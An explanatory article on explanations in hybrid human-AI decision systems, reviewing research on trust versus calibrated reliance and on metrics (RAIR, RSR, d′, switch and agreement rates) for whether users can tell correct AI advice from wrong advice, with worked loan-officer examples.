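# Explanations in hybrid human-AI systems: research questions on trust and calibrated reliance

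## Hybrid intelligence and the questions it raised about explanations

Hybrid intelligence is the combination of human and machine intelligence to reach goals that neither could reach alone. Often the two share a decision, as when a doctor reads a scan with a program's diagnosis on the screen, or a bank employee weighs a program's recommendation about a loan. Many such artificial intelligence (AI) systems use machine learning, in which a computer works out its own decision procedure from past data. The procedure can be so complex that nobody can readily see how the system reached a particular output. The UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Interpretable machine learning* (2020) describes this difficulty for legislators. Designers often respond by adding an explanation, which is information for the user about how or why the system reached its output. They hope it will help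 people know when the machine is right.

Akata, Balliet and colleagues, nearly all of them at Dutch universities, turned the idea into a research programme in *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (2020). Their definition requires machines to augment human intellect, not replace it. The AI systems of the time could match human experts within a very narrow range and fail outside it. Users might overestimate that range and give a system work it could not do, so the paper recommended keeping human experts in the loop. That safeguard depends on the experts noticing when the system has gone wrong.

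The agenda divides the work into four challenges. Collaborative hybrid intelligence concerns how AI systems can work in synergy with people, and adaptive hybrid intelligence concerns how they can learn from people and a changing environment. Responsible hybrid intelligence covers ethical and legal behaviour. Explainable hybrid intelligence covers how people and machines can share and explain their awareness, goals and strategies. In one of its scenarios, which needs all four, a robot dog keeps a teenage leukaemia patient company in hospital, answers simple questions about diet, passes harder ones to the right member of the medical team, and explains medical terms while keeping track of what it has already explained.

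### One decision, step by step

A loan is a simpler case, and it has the same parts as most of the decisions that researchers study.

1. **Case.** An application reaches a loan officer, with figures on income, debts and past payments.
2. **AI advice.** A system trained on earlier loans recommends refusal.
3. **Explanation.** The screen shows that the applicant's existing debts weighed most heavily.
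4. **Human decision.** The officer follows the recommendation or overrules it.
5. **Outcome.** The applicant repays or defaults, which shows whether the advice was right.

The last step often comes late or never. A default can take years, and if the officer refuses the loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid. When deciding, the officer must judge the advice using only the application, the explanation and past experience.

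### Kinds of explanation

The same refusal can come with very different explanations. The figures in this table are invented.

| Kind | What the officer might see | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | Debt counted most against the applicant; payment record counted in favour | A calculation of how much each input contributed |
| Saliency map | For images: a heat map over the part of a chest X-ray that drove a diagnosis | The same kind of calculation, applied to pixels |
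| Similar examples | Three past applicants with similar figures, two of whom defaulted | A search through the training data |
| Counterfactual | "With €300 less in monthly debt payments, the advice would have been to approve" | A search for a small change that reverses the output |
| Rule | "If debt payments exceed 40% of income, refuse" | The model itself, if it is simple enough, or a simpler stand-in for it |
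| Confidence score | "78% likely to be correct" | The model's own estimate of probability |
| Free text | "The payment record is good, but existing debts leave little room for another instalment" | Templates or a language model |

A confidence score gives no reason for the advice, but researchers and designers often treat it as part of the explanation because it is directly relevant to deciding whether to follow that advice.

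Feature importance is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each input *xᵢ* by a learned weight *θᵢ* and adds up the results, so each input's effect on this applicant's score is *θᵢxᵢ*. In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, Biran and McKeown (2017) compared this effect with the input's usual effect, estimated by multiplying the weight by the input's average value among cases of the predicted class. The comparison reveals what they call missing evidence. Suppose a long credit history is usually the main support for an approval, and the system has approved someone with hardly any credit history. The officer has a reason to look again because the usual support is missing.

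More complex models have no such weights to read off. One common method, LIME, fits a small linear model to the complex model's behaviour around the case at hand. Another, SHAP, measures how the output changes as inputs are added one at a time, and averages each input's contribution over the possible orders. The contributions add up to the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. Smashing Magazine's *Beyond The Black Box* (2025), a guide for designers, also uses a loan to show what SHAP adds. A plain ranking shows that credit score and income mattered, while SHAP values also show whether each one raised or lowered the model's output.

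All of these are local explanations, which concern one output. A global explanation describes how the system works in general, for instance which inputs it uses across all applicants. Akata and colleagues point out that everyday explanations are contrastive: someone who asks why the bank refused a loan wants to know why it refused instead of approving. A counterfactual gives something close to this. Everyday explanations are also selective. People expect one or two causes and would be confused by the complete chain of causes.

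Selecting causes to suit the listener makes it easier for an explanation to depart from what the system did. Van Harmelen, who co-wrote the agenda, distinguishes two kinds of explanation in *Hybrid Intelligence*, a set of slides on the agenda. Faithful explanations describe the mechanics of the model, perhaps at a higher level of abstraction, while rational reconstructions justify the decision without necessarily describing how the machine reached it. The difference matters most when the advice is wrong. If the system refused a loan because someone left a digit out of the applicant's income, a faithful explanation may show the officer an implausibly low income, while a reconstruction may give a plausible justification based on debt.

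### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the user's expectation that the system will help in an uncertain situation. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice. Trust does not always predict reliance. A loan officer who distrusts the system may still follow it because the queue is long or because overruling it means extra paperwork. Another officer who thinks highly of the system may overrule it because of something the applicant said. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence about what people do.

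Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means judging each piece of advice individually, following it when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong.

Calibration is the corresponding idea for trust. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems (2025)* describes it as the process by which users adjust their confidence to match the system's actual reliability. Trust can be calibrated on average, as when an officer believes that the system is right four times in five and it is. It can also be calibrated case by case, so that the officer's confidence falls when a particular recommendation is less reliable. An officer whose trust is perfectly calibrated on average may still not know which fifth of the recommendations is wrong.

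### The evidence behind the 2020 claim

Akata and colleagues treated the benefit of explanations as established. "Studies consistently show that explanations significantly increase users' trust," they wrote, adding in the same sentence that explanations make users better at assessing whether an algorithmic decision is accurate. They cited no study for the sentence, and later experiments conflict with it. Research available by 2020 supported some parts of it much better than others.

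The oldest strand concerns expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that applied rules drawn from human specialists. Akata and colleagues recall that users of such systems rated the ability to explain decisions as the most desirable feature. This matches the survey in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981), in which 146 physicians rated 15 possible demands on a computer consultant from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). Explaining its decisions came first, at 1.42, while never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45. More than half of the physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing, though the ratings did not differ noticeably between subgroups. The survey recorded what physicians wanted from a system but did not test whether explanations helped them catch a bad diagnosis.

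Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, noted that there was little evidence for the supposed influence of explanations on users' confidence. They ran an experiment in which twenty practising auditors used a simulated expert system with three kinds of explanation: a trace of the reasoning steps, a justification for them, and an account of the overall strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' beliefs most. Ye and Johnson expected the same result in other fields where, as in auditing, people cannot easily verify whether a decision is correct. But greater acceptance is an ambiguous result in such fields, because a persuasive justification for bad advice would also increase it.

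The next body of work was on recommender systems, which suggest films or products, and researchers usually judged explanations there by user satisfaction. Biran and McKeown describe a study from 2000 in which users of a film recommender preferred simple, conclusive justifications, such as a favourite actor. Justifications that included the model's confidence scored lower than no justification at all, even though confidence is some of the information most relevant to whether users should accept a recommendation. Researchers in this area did later distinguish persuasion, which makes a user more likely to try an item, from effectiveness, which helps the user estimate correctly how good the item will be.

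Biran and McKeown's own experiment, which Akata and colleagues do not cite, is the closest match to the second half of the 2020 claim. A classifier predicted whether the stock prices of 487 large American companies would rise or fall over ten business days. In 1,948 questions, 33 online workers with no special financial knowledge decided whether to buy or avoid a stock, for virtual money. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw a chart of the main inputs, a short text, or both.

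| | Prediction only | Chart and text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 23.9% | 32.2% |
| Agreement with the classifier | 85.2% | 81.3% |
| Said the information helped | 45.8% | 84.4% |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 2.54 | 3.38 |

Biran and McKeown concluded that the explanations helped people recognise wrong predictions, since accuracy went up while agreement went down. This is evidence of better judgement, but it is fragile. Tossing a coin would have produced about 50% correct choices, far more than any group managed. The workers seldom bought, and they could hardly have scored so low unless most of the stocks rose. In a rising market, simply buying more often improves the score, and people who saw the chart and text did buy more of the stocks that went up (26.6%, against 15.5%). Some of the gain may therefore reflect a greater willingness to buy rather than better judgement. The study also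 gives no support to the other half of the claim, that explanations raise trust, unless satisfaction counts as trust.

Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, reviewed the wider literature for DARPA, the American defence research agency, a year before the agenda appeared. They urged researchers to report their experiments more fully, including participants, measures and control conditions, and to evaluate how well the person and the machine perform together. Such advice is hard to reconcile with the word "consistently". By 2020 there was decent evidence that people want and like explanations, and some evidence that explanations make advice more acceptable. It was still unclear whether explanations help users tell correct advice from wrong advice or mainly make users readier to accept any advice.

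### The agenda's five questions

Akata and colleagues ended their discussion of explanation with five research questions, here in slightly simpler words:

- How can people and machines build shared representations, of the outside world and of the problem-solving itself, on which explanations can draw?
- Which types of explanation make a decision process more transparent and understandable?
- How can systems communicate explanations so that they "improve the user's trust" and lead to successful collaboration?
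- How can explanations suit the needs and capabilities of each user?
- How can researchers evaluate the quality and strength of an explanation?

In the third question, the aim is to raise trust, which is different from calibrating it. To see how much the two aims can differ, suppose the loan system gives correct advice on 80 of 100 applications, and an officer who cannot tell good advice from bad follows 70% of each kind. The officer follows 56 correct recommendations and 14 wrong ones, and rejects 24 correct ones and 6 wrong ones. Because the only choices are to approve or refuse, rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer, so the officer gets 62 applications right.

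If a merely persuasive explanation is added and the officer follows 90% of all advice, underreliance falls from 24 cases to 8, overreliance rises from 14 to 18, and the officer gets 74 right. This is a success by the standard of the third question, and the bank is better off too. But an officer who followed every recommendation would get 80 right, the same as the system alone. A second officer, who follows 76 of the correct recommendations and only 10 of the wrong ones, gets 86 right while accepting less advice than the persuaded officer. Only the second officer achieves human-AI synergy, a joint result better than either the person or the machine could produce alone, provided that this officer would get fewer than 86 right unaided. Since the agenda defines hybrid intelligence by goals that neither side can reach alone, meeting that definition depends more on calibration in each case than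 on trust.

"Trust" in the third question may well mean warranted trust, since the paper raises concerns about users who overestimate a system, and its claim about existing studies mentions accuracy alongside trust. But a researcher who takes the question literally will measure whether trust went up and count the persuaded officer as a good result. Formal measures can distinguish the two officers, but only if experimenters record which advice was wrong.

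### How later work restated the questions

Calibration soon became the more common term. The 2021 doctoral thesis *C-XAI* already described the effect of explanations on trust calibration as a main research question, and noted that studies often assumed users would think the explanations through. Practical guidance still aims both to build trust and to calibrate it. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of a design guidebook, opens by calling explanations "critical for building trust" and then asks how much the user should trust the system.

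In hybrid intelligence research, the question of how to suit explanations to the user has grown to include who the user is. Dudzik, van der Waa and colleagues (2024), in *Viewpoint*, applied the four challenges to lifestyle support for people with type 2 diabetes, after design sessions with general practitioners, lifestyle coaches, diabetes researchers and others. Participants observed that developers often overestimate patients' ability to use such products, which tend to require considerable digital and medical literacy. Dudzik and colleagues want systems that keep a changing model of each patient and of how the beliefs and goals of patients, doctors and families differ. Differences between users matter for explanations because a chart that lets a doctor spot a mistaken recommendation may be meaningless to the patient. No patients took part in the sessions, which Dudzik and colleagues call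 a major limitation.

The field has also had its own conference series, Hybrid Human-Artificial Intelligence (HHAI), since 2022. At the 2025 meeting, Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues wrote in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* that opaque machines are hard for people to "comprehend and trust appropriately". The 2020 agenda, which Neerincx co-authored, had instead referred to improving trust. The 2025 paper lists trust calibration and trust repair (restoring trust after a failure) among the popular topics of research on human-machine teams. One of the simulated environments it describes puts a person in a warehouse with a robot that experimenters can set to be 100% or 70% reliable. The robot responds to its own failures with an apology, a denial, a promise, an explanation or nothing. Because experimenters control the robot's reliability, they can test whether a user's trust follows it, or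 whether an explanation raises trust in the 70% reliable robot as much as in the fully reliable one.

Results from such set-ups are still hard to combine. Verhagen and colleagues note that researchers have used most of these environments only once or twice, and that of two related studies on how trust develops, one used a first-person shooter game and the other a two-dimensional search-and-rescue task. They propose shared, adjustable environments in which researchers could vary the explanation, the machine's behaviour and the team while keeping the rest of the task the same.

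## Measuring whether users can tell correct AI decisions from wrong ones

The persuaded loan officer got more applications right but did not get better at discrimination, the ability to tell correct AI advice from wrong advice. Only the officer's acceptance tendency rose, which is the general readiness to accept AI advice whether it is right or wrong. Experimenters have to measure the two separately to find out whether an explanation helps people recognise mistakes, but the most common measures combine them.

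### Accuracy, agreement and switching

Final accuracy is the share of decisions users get right after seeing the AI's advice. The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the AI's. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which the user then switched to the AI's answer.

Measures of agreement and switching do not reflect whether the advice was correct. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* with an AI that is right in 7 of 10 cases and a user who follows 7 of its 10 recommendations, so the agreement rate is 70%. If the user follows the seven correct recommendations, all ten decisions are right. If the user instead overrules three correct recommendations and follows all the wrong ones, only four decisions are right, at the same agreement rate.

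Final accuracy does depend on which advice was wrong, but the persuaded officer's improvement follows a general rule. Suppose the AI is right with probability *p* and the user follows a share *A* of its advice, chosen blindly. In a task with two possible answers, the user is right after following correct advice or rejecting wrong advice, so

expected accuracy = *pA* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*A*

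For any AI that does better than a coin toss, 2*p* − 1 is positive, and accuracy rises with *A*.

The formula also shows that blind users, who cannot tell correct recommendations from wrong ones, can on average at best match the AI, by following every recommendation. In a short experiment, however, they may beat it by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that a blind user who follows 7 of 10 recommendations from a 70% accurate AI will beat it 18.3% of the time. With 100 decisions and a 60% accurate AI, a blind user who follows 95 recommendations still has a 31.4% chance of beating it.

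Schoeffer and colleagues' reanalysis of an experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that overall agreement and accuracy can hide whether people distinguish correct advice from wrong advice. The AI was right in about 67% of cases. People who saw static explanations followed 86% of its advice and got 61.5% of decisions right, while people who saw interactive explanations followed 88% and got 60.7% right. The reanalysis breakdown implies that the static group accepted about 85% of the correct advice and 87% of the wrong advice, and the interactive group accepted 86% and 92%. Neither group could tell correct advice from wrong, and both got most decisions right because they usually followed a fairly accurate system.

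Schoeffer and colleagues propose a score, *Q*, for the quality of reliance. It places a user's accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is the worst accuracy possible given the share of advice the user accepts and 1 is the best. *Q* is useful for comparing how well people with similar acceptance rates tell correct advice from wrong, but it also varies with the acceptance rate itself. With a 70% accurate AI, a user who accepts half the advice at random scores 0.5 on average, while one who accepts 70% of it at random scores 0.3.

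Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, similarly criticise agreement and switch rates in medicine. They analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 practitioners in four diagnostic studies. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, yet the AI's effect on decision quality varied widely. Clinicians reading MRI scans tended to keep their first answers, which undermined the AI's potential benefit. Agreement can still be high in such cases because clinicians and a competent AI will often reach the same answer independently.

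### Eight sequences of answers

Experimenters can measure how AI advice changes users' answers by asking for an answer before and after showing the advice. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible sequences. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how researchers classify these sequences and identifies three views.

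| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
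| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view ignores the user's first answer and compares only the AI's advice with the final decision. On this view, a doctor who thinks a scan is clear, sees the AI wrongly give the same answer and sends the patient home has over-relied on the AI, even though it didn't change the decision. A doctor who spots the tumour but changes their mind because of the AI's wrong advice gets the same label.

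The appropriateness view distinguishes these doctors by counting only the four sequences in which the first answer and the advice differ in correctness. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, who introduced this view, give two reasons for leaving out the other sequences. When the person and the AI agree throughout, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. When both start out wrong and the person ends up right, they regard the result as collaboration, not reliance. The view therefore misses the benefit of an explanation that leads a user to notice that both had made the same mistake, even though such an explanation would be very valuable.

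Researchers who take the dominance view keep all eight sequences and assess whether the technology's influence helped or harmed. In their terms, a user who replaces a wrong answer with the AI's correct one shows "beneficial over-reliance", which is a contradiction if overreliance means accepting wrong advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

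### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

The appropriateness view leads to two ratios. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) concerns cases in which the user was first wrong and the AI was right:

RAIR = number of those cases in which the user switched to the right answer ÷ number of all such cases

Relative self-reliance (RSR) concerns cases in which the user was first right and the AI was wrong:

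RSR = number of those cases in which the user kept the right answer ÷ number of all such cases

Both run from 0 to 1, and a user with perfect discrimination who acts on it scores 1 on both.

In a hypothetical set of 100 loan applications, the AI is right on 75. Before seeing its advice, a loan officer is right on 55 of those 75 and on 15 of the other 25, for an accuracy of 70%. The officer and the AI therefore disagree on 35 applications, with the AI right on 20 and the officer right on 15. The table compares two ways the officer might handle these disagreements, assuming the officer never changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

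| | Cautious officer | Compliant officer |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to correct advice (out of 20) | 8 | 12 |
| Keeps a right answer against wrong advice (out of 15) | 12 | 8 |
| RAIR | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| RSR | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Switch rate | 31% | 54% |
| Final accuracy | 75% | 75% |

Both officers finish at 75%, but the cautious officer is much better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. The cautious officer gives way to 40% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice, while the compliant officer gives way to 60% and 47%.

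An experimenter could not have counted these cases without the first answers. *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an AI that is right ten times and wrong ten times, and a person whose first answers are right ten times. If eight of those right answers fall on cases where the AI is also right, the person will look very good at accepting correct advice, mostly because the AI confirmed what they already thought.

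The first experiment to report the two ratios in full shows that researchers have to read them together. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, and after each one saw the AI's verdict and could revise their answer. One group also saw which words had most influenced the AI, as calculated with LIME. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose reviews so that half of its verdicts in the experiment were wrong.

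| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 53.9% | 56.3% |

People in the advice-only group were stubborn. They rejected 72% of the wrong advice that contradicted them and 70% of the correct advice. Stubbornness alone produces a high RSR, but Schemmer and colleagues took the group's high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

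The highlighted words raised RAIR by nine points, a borderline significant change (*p* = 0.05), and lowered RSR by a little over two points, which was not significant. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people did not simply accept more advice, because that would also have lowered RSR significantly. This is plausible, but with about a hundred people per group, the fall in RSR could be real even though it was not significant. Settling the question requires a measure that combines the two ratios.

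### Separating discrimination from acceptance

Psychologists have such a measure in signal detection theory, which they developed for tasks like picking out a faint tone from noise. A listener who answers "yes" to everything will catch every tone, so the number of tones caught says little about hearing. The remedy is to count false alarms as well. Applied to advice, the "signal" is that the advice is correct, and the experimenter needs two rates:

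- the hit rate *H*, the share of correct advice that the user accepts
- the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of wrong advice that the user accepts

The theory assumes that each piece of advice leaves the user with an impression of how credible it is. Correct advice seems more credible on average, but the impressions overlap, so some wrong advice looks better than some correct advice. The user accepts whatever passes a certain threshold. If the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, one for correct and one for wrong advice, the two rates reveal both the distance between the curves and the position of the threshold:

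*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −0.5 [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. *d′* ("d-prime") measures how well the user tells correct advice from wrong advice, and it is 0 when the user accepts both equally often. The criterion *c* is negative for a user inclined to accept advice and positive for one inclined to reject it.

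Suppose an AI gives advice on 100 cases and is right in 75. Each case has only two possible answers, so rejecting wrong advice always gives the right one. Without explanations, users accept 60% of the correct advice and 40% of the wrong advice, so they get 45 cases right by accepting advice and 15 by rejecting it. The table adds two hypothetical explanations, one merely persuasive and one informative.

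| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *H* | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| *F* | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| All advice accepted | 55% | 76% | 60% |
| Final accuracy | 60% | 69% | 70% |
| *d′* | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.05 |
| *c* | 0 | −0.59 | 0 |

The persuasive explanation raises accuracy by nine points but leaves *d′* unchanged. Users accept more correct advice and more wrong advice, and are no better at telling them apart. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would still report a success. The informative explanation achieves almost the same accuracy by doubling *d′*.

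The difference would matter if the AI got worse. If its accuracy fell to 50% and users behaved as before, the persuasive explanation would lower users' accuracy from 60% to 58.5%, while users with the informative explanation would still get 70% of cases right.

A low threshold is not always a fault, however. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, gives the threshold that maximises expected value. Rewritten for accepting advice, it is

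*β** = (probability that advice is wrong ÷ probability that it is correct) × (stakes when advice is wrong ÷ stakes when it is correct)

The stakes are the value of the right response plus the loss from the wrong one. The user should accept advice if the impression it makes is at least *β** times as probable for correct advice as for wrong advice. With a 75% accurate AI and equal stakes for correct and wrong advice, *β** is one third, so users should accept even advice that looks somewhat doubtful. If the stakes are three times as high when the advice is wrong, *β** is 1 and a neutral threshold (*c* = 0) is best. A bank that loses far more from a default than it earns from a good loan may therefore be right to want its officers to question the AI's approvals more than its refusals. On this account, users over-rely on AI when their threshold is too lenient for the stakes, so an experimenter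 cannot diagnose overreliance without specifying the stakes.

An explanation could lower the criterion *c* by making users less demanding or by making all advice look more credible by the same amount. Researchers cannot tell which happened from acceptance rates alone.

If the experimenter counts only disagreements, as in the appropriateness view, *H* is the same as RAIR and *F* is 1 − RSR. The cautious officer then has a *d′* of 0.59 and the compliant officer 0.34. For the hotel reviews, converting the group averages in the same way gives a *d′* of 0.04 with advice only and 0.23 with highlighted words, while *c* falls from 0.56 to 0.40. This suggests that the explanations made people more willing to accept advice and slightly better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, though a *d′* of 0.23 is still poor. These estimates are rough because a *d′* calculated from average rates is not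 exactly the average of individual *d′* values.

Calculating *d′* for each person is difficult because each person sees few cases in which the AI is wrong. Someone whose initial judgement was right on about half of the eight reviews that the AI got wrong would have only four chances to accept wrong advice against their own judgement. If they reject all four, *F* is zero, and *z*(0) is minus infinity. The usual correction adds one half to the number of acceptances and one to the number of cases, giving 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.1, but with so few cases the result depends heavily on the correction. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025), on explanations in recommender systems, uses other indices, including *A′*, which runs from 0.5 for no discrimination to 1 for perfect discrimination, and *B″*, which measures bias. These are easier to interpret, but they don't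 solve the shortage of cases in which the AI was wrong.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest application of *d′* and *c* among these works. It reanalyses ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks from skin cancer to deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. In signal detection terms, *H* is 0.34 and *F* is 0.20, which gives a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63. People had some ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice, but they were reluctant to change their minds even though the AI was right 77% of the time.

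Berger and colleagues also looked at 16 conditions from four of the datasets. They expected explanations to increase discrimination and make people more willing to accept advice, but found no clear overall pattern in either. The comparison is loose because in three of the conditions people saw an explanation without the AI's answer, and in another they saw the answer and the AI's accuracy but no explanation of the individual case.

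### Answering before or after seeing the advice

Researchers can observe disagreement directly only under a sequential protocol, in which users commit to an answer before they see the advice. Under a concurrent protocol, users see the case and the advice together and answer once. Of the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential protocol and four used a concurrent one; some used both.

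With a concurrent protocol, the experimenter cannot separate users' judgment of the advice from their prior knowledge. Suppose the loan officer from the count example ignores the AI and submits their initial answers to all 100 cases. These match 55 of the 75 correct recommendations and 10 of the 25 wrong ones. An experimenter who knows only the final answers would calculate *H* = 0.73, *F* = 0.40 and *d′* = 0.88, even though the officer never looked at the advice.

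It is not exactly an error for *d′* to reflect people's own knowledge, since knowing the answer is one way to know whether advice is correct, and in a two-choice task it is enough on its own. But *d′* alone does not show whether the advice or its explanation contributed anything. To find out, the experimenter needs to compare randomly assigned groups, including one that sees advice without explanations. If people with explanations have a higher *d′* than that group, their own knowledge cannot account for the difference.

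If participants' answers before seeing the AI's advice are missing, researchers can also use answers from a separate group that works without AI. Berger and colleagues did this for four of their ten datasets. If 40% of unaided people disagree with a correct recommendation and 30% of people who see it still disagree, then an estimated quarter of those who would have disagreed accepted the advice. This estimate describes the group and cannot identify which individuals switched. The method also counted any movement away from the AI's recommendation as zero acceptance, so it does not show when advice made people less likely to agree with the AI.

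The sequential protocol avoids these problems by making people judge each case before they see the AI's advice. Many people who work with AI never do this, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out in defence of concurrent designs, and requiring it may improve their decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Green and Chen in which people did best when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the system's recommendation. A sequential experiment may therefore miss the overreliance of a busy user who would glance at the advice and barely look at the case.

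Asking people to answer before they see the advice may also exaggerate underreliance, because people tend to anchor on an answer they have committed to. This could explain some of the reluctance in Berger and colleagues' datasets. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an image-classification experiment in which Tejeda and colleagues compared the two protocols directly. People who answered first followed less of the advice, which brought their acceptance rate closer to the AI's accuracy of 59%, but their final answers were less accurate than those of people who saw the advice immediately. This result and Green and Chen's point in different directions, so no simple correction can convert a score from one protocol into a score from the other.

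### Proxy tasks and ratings

Some experimenters use a proxy task, in which participants look at an explanation and predict what the AI will decide instead of making a decision themselves. They assume that people who can predict the system understand it, and will therefore know when to follow it. Other experimenters ask people how much they trust or like a system.

Buçinca and colleagues tested both shortcuts with pictures of 24 plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right 75% of the time. Its inductive explanations showed four other plates that the AI classed as similar and left the participant to draw the conclusion. Its deductive explanations listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. Either kind could expose a mistake. For example, one list included bacon and avocado for a plate of beets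 and apples, and pictures of sweet potato fries appeared beside a plate of churros.

In the proxy task, 183 participants saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's decision. In the actual task, 65 other participants made the decision themselves, with the AI's recommendation and an explanation. They saw one kind of explanation for half of the plates and the other kind for the rest.

| | Inductive (similar plates) | Deductive (ingredients) |
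|---|---|---|
| **Proxy task** | | |
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| **Actual task** | | |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Right when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

In the proxy task, people preferred inductive explanations, and their performance did not differ between the two types. In the actual task, people trusted and preferred deductive explanations but caught many more of the AI's errors with inductive ones. A designer who relied on the proxy task would therefore have been wrong about both preference and performance. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and obtained the same main results.

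The researchers suggest that effort explains the reversal. Participants had to study the explanations to do the proxy task, and they found ingredient lists more demanding. In the actual task, people could skip a demanding explanation and accept the recommendation, perhaps taking the explanation's complexity as a sign of competence. An accompanying study fits this account. It asked 11 people to think aloud during the actual task, which forced them to attend to the explanations. Eight preferred the inductive ones, as participants had in the proxy task.

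The results also show why accuracy is not enough. The AI was right on three quarters of the plates, so a 15-point advantage on its errors added less than four points to total accuracy, which did not differ significantly between the explanations. Deductive explanations, which were trusted more, went with less discrimination and more acceptance. The *d′* calculated from the averages is about 0.83 with deductive explanations and 1.10 with inductive ones, and *c* is −0.46 and −0.22 respectively.

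It is less clear that either kind of explanation was better than none. People who saw explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the 19 people who saw only the recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues describe this as an improvement, but they did not report how well the recommendation-only group did when the AI was wrong. The six-point difference could have come entirely from people accepting more of the AI's recommendations, as in the example of the persuasive explanation.

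### Metrics in published studies

Researchers have known about these problems for some years, but Raees and Papangelis conclude that the field has no agreed metric. They searched for publications since 2018 and, from 729 results, found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. They excluded experiments that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching, so these 22 are among the more careful. Sixteen reported accuracy, thirteen overreliance, ten RAIR and nine RSR. Eight reported underreliance, eight agreement rates and eight switch rates.

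Papers use the word "overreliance" for different quantities. The cautious officer from the count example accepted 13 of the 25 wrong recommendations, so overreliance is 52% on the traditional view. On the appropriateness view, only the 15 wrong recommendations that contradicted the officer's own right answer count. The officer accepted three of them, so overreliance is 20%. Raees and Papangelis list a formula that divides the same three cases by all 35 disagreements, which gives 9%. Schoeffer and colleagues apply the word to a user's overall behaviour when the share of advice accepted exceeds the AI's accuracy. By that standard the officer, who accepts 76% of the advice from a 75% accurate AI, over-relies very slightly.

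"Appropriate reliance" also has more than one definition. In 2022, Schemmer and colleagues defined it as scoring above chance on both RAIR and RSR. In 2023, they required human-AI synergy, which their participants did not achieve. Readers who compare the conclusions of two studies may therefore be comparing results judged by different standards. If experimenters published the counts for all eight sequences, others could recalculate whichever metric they preferred.

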